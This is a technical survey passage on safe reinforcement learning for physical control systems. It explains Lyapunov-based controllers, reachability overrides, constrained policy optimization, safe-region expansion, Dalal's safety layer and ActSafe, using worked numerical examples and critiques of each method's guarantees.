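The proof uses a Lyapunov function, L, a number that the designer calculates from the state and that falls as the system moves towards its goal. L often resembles energy. For example, a ball rolling across a floor loses kinetic energy to friction, so it must eventually stop, even if nobody can say where. Suppose L is positive everywhere outside the goal region, and every allowed action either brings the system into the region or lowers L by at least Δ. The system then reaches the region from state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. If it took any longer, L would fall to zero or below outside the region, where it has to be positive. All the controllers have to lower the same function, because switching between two controllers can be unsafe even if each is safe by itself.

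Perkins and Barto's main example is a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to build up energy. In their units the energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Once the energy reaches exactly 2, the motor can switch off, and the pendulum will coast up to the top. The Lyapunov function is therefore L = 2 − E.

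Torque in the direction of motion always adds energy to the pendulum. Perkins and Barto designed one controller that applies this torque at full strength and another that applies it at half strength, and proved that each adds at least a fixed amount of energy per second. If that amount were 0.05, the pendulum would need at most 40 choices of controller to reach an energy of 2. The energy never passes 2, so the pendulum can't reach dangerous speeds.

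They compared four agents, each with less of this knowledge than the one before, over 25 runs of 20,000 trials. The table shows test trials, in which the agents did not explore. A trial stopped after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| Controllers available | Share of first ten trials reaching the goal | Average time, first ten trials | Average time, last 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
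| Two that always add energy | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque either way, plus one for balancing, without the switch-off at energy 2 | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

Only the first agent reached the goal in every trial, and its longest trial took 35.2 seconds. But it ended up the slowest, taking about 12% longer than the fourth agent. The pendulum gains little energy while moving slowly, so a faster policy briefly pushes against the motion to turn it around. This momentarily lowers the energy, which the first agent's controllers never do.

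The experiment is better evidence about reliability than about preventing damage, because switching off the motor at an energy of 2 kept the second and third agents within the same energy limit. The designer also knew the pendulum's equations exactly. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find, and that their method mainly suits tasks such as bringing a system to a target or keeping it there.

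### Overriding the learner

Another approach lets the learner choose any action and overrides it only when necessary. Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin published a method of this kind, based on reachability analysis, in 2011, and Gillula developed it further in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (2013). Before learning starts, the engineer calculates the set of states from which a crash may be unavoidable. The learner controls the robot outside this set, and a safe controller takes over at the boundary.

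In the previous section's braking example, the learner could drive at 2 m/s until it was 2.5 meters from the wall. The override would also stop a learner that had learned nothing, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works.

The guarantee depends on the assumed bound on disturbances. If the bound is too low, the robot may crash, and if it is too high, the safe controller will interrupt the learner needlessly. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, therefore estimated the disturbances while the robot was operating. If the example robot found that slopes and bumps never reduced its braking by more than 0.05 m/s², the safe controller could take over as late as 2.1 meters from the wall. However, a learned bound depends on the data, and it may be too low if the next patch of floor is steeper.

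Some of these tests used real machines, whereas Perkins and Barto's pendulum was simulated. In Gillula's thesis, a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. In the 2012 work, a quadrotor learned to control its altitude and outperformed the researchers' hand-tuned controller while staying safe. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, later proposed a reachability framework that works with any learning algorithm and requires only approximate knowledge of the system.

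The main limitation is computation. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* reports that one group needed three days to compute the safe set of a system with four state dimensions, and that exact computation is intractable above five. That rules out exact computation for a seven-joint arm, which has fourteen state dimensions.

### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) handled far larger systems by accepting a weaker kind of limit. Its method, CPO, trains a neural-network policy while keeping the policy's expected total cost below a limit d. CPO needs no Lyapunov function or model of the robot's dynamics, but its guarantee assumes that the first policy already meets the limit.

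At each update, the agent runs its current policy, π, and uses the data to predict the cost of a slightly different policy, π′:

predicted cost of π′ = cost of π + (average extra cost of the actions π′ would choose) / (1 − γ)

It then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those that have a predicted cost of at most d and differ from π by at most a set amount δ. For example, if the current cost is 8 and the limit is 10, the agent may make a change predicted to add 1.5 but not one predicted to add 3. The new policy has to be similar to π because the prediction averages over the states that π visits, and a very different policy would visit other states.

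Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit:

true cost of π′ ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average extra cost of the new policy's actions in any state. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε, or 140 if ε is 0.1. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative in this case. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make learning extremely slow.

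In practice, CPO also approximates the update and estimates costs from samples, so a policy may exceed the limit. If the agent then can't find a small change that satisfies the limit, it makes a recovery update that only lowers the cost. The researchers usually also added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

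"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots, the largest a humanoid with 102 state dimensions and 10 action dimensions. In one task, the agent earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a region narrower than the circle. In another, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every test. A Lagrangian method with a gradually adjusted penalty usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout it.

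Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. For a four-legged robot running in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high safety costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO finds the weight automatically, which is a practical advantage even without a useful guarantee.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses updates that have no acceptable solution. Its method improves the reward, then projects the policy back to one that meets the constraint. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or beat earlier ones on both reward and constraint satisfaction.

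Achiam and colleagues claim that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, but *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning. The second description seems more accurate for the version used in practice. Even a perfect version would limit only the average cost, not the cost of each run.

### Enlarging a safe region

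Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, returned to Lyapunov functions but didn't require an exact model. Their agent starts with a rough model of the system, whose errors it learns with a Gaussian process, and a policy that works near the goal. It then tries to enlarge the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the system to the goal without leaving the set.

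To check a candidate region, the agent has to show that the Lyapunov function, v, will decrease at every state in it. No computer can check infinitely many states one by one, so the agent checks the points x of a grid and requires an extra margin:

upper bound on the next value of v < v(x) − Kτ

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and the constant K limits how quickly the change in v can vary between nearby states. For example, if K = 3, τ = 0.01 and v(x) is 0.5, the agent must be confident that the next value will be below 0.47. This margin of 0.03 guarantees a decrease at every state between the grid points. Very close to the goal, where v is below 0.03, no action can pass this test because v is never negative, so the method has to rely on the known safety of the starting policy there.

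Within the region, the agent picks the state and action whose result is most uncertain, among those that keep the system in the region. It takes a measurement there, updates the model and policy, and calculates a new region. With a probability chosen in advance, the system never leaves the true region of attraction. This guarantee covers every step of the run, unlike a limit on average cost.

The guarantee needs several assumptions besides the starting policy and rough model:

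- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The system and the policy change smoothly, at rates the designer can bound.
- The designer has a valid Lyapunov function.
- The Gaussian process's error bounds are correct.

Dalal and colleagues objected that the method requires knowledge of the specific system, and that a neural network might change too sharply for the smoothness bound to be useful. As and colleagues added that it assumes a simulator from which the agent can collect data. The theory's measuring rule also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region.

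The experiment used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the agent had a much better policy and a larger safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen. But to learn faster, the researchers replaced the theory's conservative error bounds with a fixed two standard deviations. The stated probability then applied to each state separately instead of to all states together. A Gaussian value exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 2% of the time, so a region with thousands of grid points could contain some errors.

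The pendulum has only two state dimensions. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that their grid would become too large in higher dimensions and suggest refining it only where necessary. The check doesn't have to run in real time, since the agent can keep using its last verified policy while it computes the next one.

### The smallest safe correction

Dalal and colleagues wanted to enforce a limit at every state without using a grid or a hand-built model. They added a safety layer, a short calculation that corrects the policy's proposed action before the robot carries it out.

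The layer keeps an observable safety signal, such as a temperature, below a limit C. For a distance to a wall, where larger is safer, the signal can be minus the distance. The agent predicts the next signal with a linear model:

next signal ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current signal and a is the action, a list of numbers such as two engine thrusts. The sensitivity g(s) is a list of the same length that gives the effect of each part of the action on the signal. A small neural network calculates g(s) from the state, so the model is linear only in the action. The researchers trained this network beforehand on recorded steps by minimizing the squared error of its predictions.

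If the policy proposes action μ, the layer finds the closest action that keeps the predicted signal within the limit:

minimize ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c(s) + g(s) · a ≤ C

If μ already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the shortest way to reduce the signal is to move directly against g, so the answer has the form a = μ − λg. Setting the predicted signal exactly equal to C gives the multiplier λ:

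λ = max(0, g · μ + c − C) / (g · g)

For example, suppose the proposed action is (1, 0.5), the sensitivity is (0.4, 0.2), the current signal is 0.8 and the limit is 1.0.

1. The action would raise the signal by 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, to 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit.

2. The square of the sensitivity, g · g, is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, so λ = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

3. The corrected action is (1, 0.5) − 1.5 × (0.4, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.2).

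The new prediction is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.0, which is at the limit. The calculation is fast enough to repeat at every step without searching through millions of possible actions.

### When the correction is not enough

The formula assumes that the action needs correcting for only one limit at a time. With several limits, the layer calculates a multiplier for each and uses only the largest. Suppose a robot near a corner must keep both parts of its action at or below 0.2, and its policy proposes (0.8, 0.5). If each limit has a sensitivity of 1 to its own part of the action, the multipliers are 0.6 and 0.3. The layer corrects only the first part, giving (0.2, 0.5), which still breaks the second limit. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks. They also suggest combining limits, such as by using the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal, but they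 tried this only on their simplest task.

The formula can also return actions outside the available range. Suppose the signal is already 1.1, the sensitivity is (0.04, 0.02) and the policy proposes no thrust. Then λ = 0.1/0.002 = 50, and the corrected action is (−2, −1). If each engine can produce only −1 to 1, the best possible action lowers the signal to 1.04, which is still above the limit. This problem is especially likely with heavy machines, because a force hardly changes their position in one step. The method therefore assumes that dangerous actions have short-term effects, so that one or a few corrections within the margin before each wall can prevent harm.

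### Zero violations, after training on random actions

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on the same ball and spaceship tasks on which penalties had failed. The agent set the ball's velocity directly but controlled the spaceship through the force of its engines. They trained the agent with the method Lillicrap and colleagues had developed for continuous actions.

Agents with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task, while agents without it had many, whether or not violations were penalized. The layer also made learning faster, and on the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned a good policy. A violation ended the episode, so the other agents rarely reached the target and had little reward to learn from.

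Dalal and colleagues claim that the agent never broke a limit during training, but, as with the penalties, they counted violations only in test episodes. The claim also excludes the 1,000 earlier episodes per task used to train the sensitivity network, in which the agent took random actions until it ran out of time or broke a limit. In the spaceship tasks, breaking a limit meant touching a wall, so a real spaceship might have been destroyed during these earlier episodes.

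Dalal and colleagues reply that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over at a conservative limit, before any damage occurred. This is reasonable for a data center that already has such a controller, but it adds another assumption. Existing records could also replace the random episodes if the actions in them are varied enough. When the researchers held one random action throughout each episode instead of changing it at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Varied actions therefore matter more than accurate average predictions, and the actions in a careful operator's records may not vary enough.

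### How far the assumptions have been relaxed

Later methods remove some of these requirements. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) shows how to construct Lyapunov functions for constrained MDPs, so the designer need not supply one. The ActSafe algorithm (As and colleagues, 2024) needs neither a Lyapunov function nor a grid, and it allows random disturbances.

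The ActSafe agent learns a set of plausible models of the robot's dynamics. In the simplest version, it may try a policy only if the expected cost is within the limit under every model in the set. For example, if three models predict costs of 3, 4 and 6 and the limit is 5, the agent may not try the policy. If new data rule out the model that predicts 6, the agent may try it.

In the first stage of learning, the agent chooses the permitted policies whose results are most uncertain, because data from these rule out the most models and so make more policies available. It pursues reward only in the second stage. Without the first stage, it might never find out that a better policy is safe. The safety layer has a similar flaw, according to As and colleagues, because correcting actions does not direct exploration and can make it arbitrarily poor.

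They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and that, after a finite number of episodes, the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The number of episodes required can be huge, because it grows with at least the sixth power of episode length. The limit still applies only to an expected total, and the proof still assumes smooth dynamics and costs, noise of a known kind and at least one policy that is safe from the start.

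ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety costs while learning two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that relied on its average model did incur costs but ended with a higher reward. For robots that learn from camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian processes with a group of neural networks, to which the proof doesn't directly apply. This version had far fewer violations than other methods but didn't eliminate them. It also needed 200,000 initial steps of data collection, during which the researchers did not penalize unsafe behavior. An agent with an untrained neural network still needed some other source of safe data, seven years after CPO and six after the safety layer.

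Of the 2026 methods for finite problems described earlier, the one by Shinde and colleagues allows moves with random results if the probabilities are known, but the more efficient one by Murali and colleagues still requires the result of each move to be known.

Results on real machines have been smaller in scale than those in simulation. ActSafe's main tests were all simulated. The ActSafe paper cites several methods that learned quickly and safely on real systems by adjusting a controller's settings directly, but these work only for simple controllers with a few settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention an earlier quadrotor that safely improved its own controller, though it had to return to its starting conditions between trials and the controller it learned was specific to one task. The ActSafe paper also cites agents, demonstrated on real hardware, that learn to predict which actions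 are unsafe. These agents can use larger neural networks, but their safety depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.
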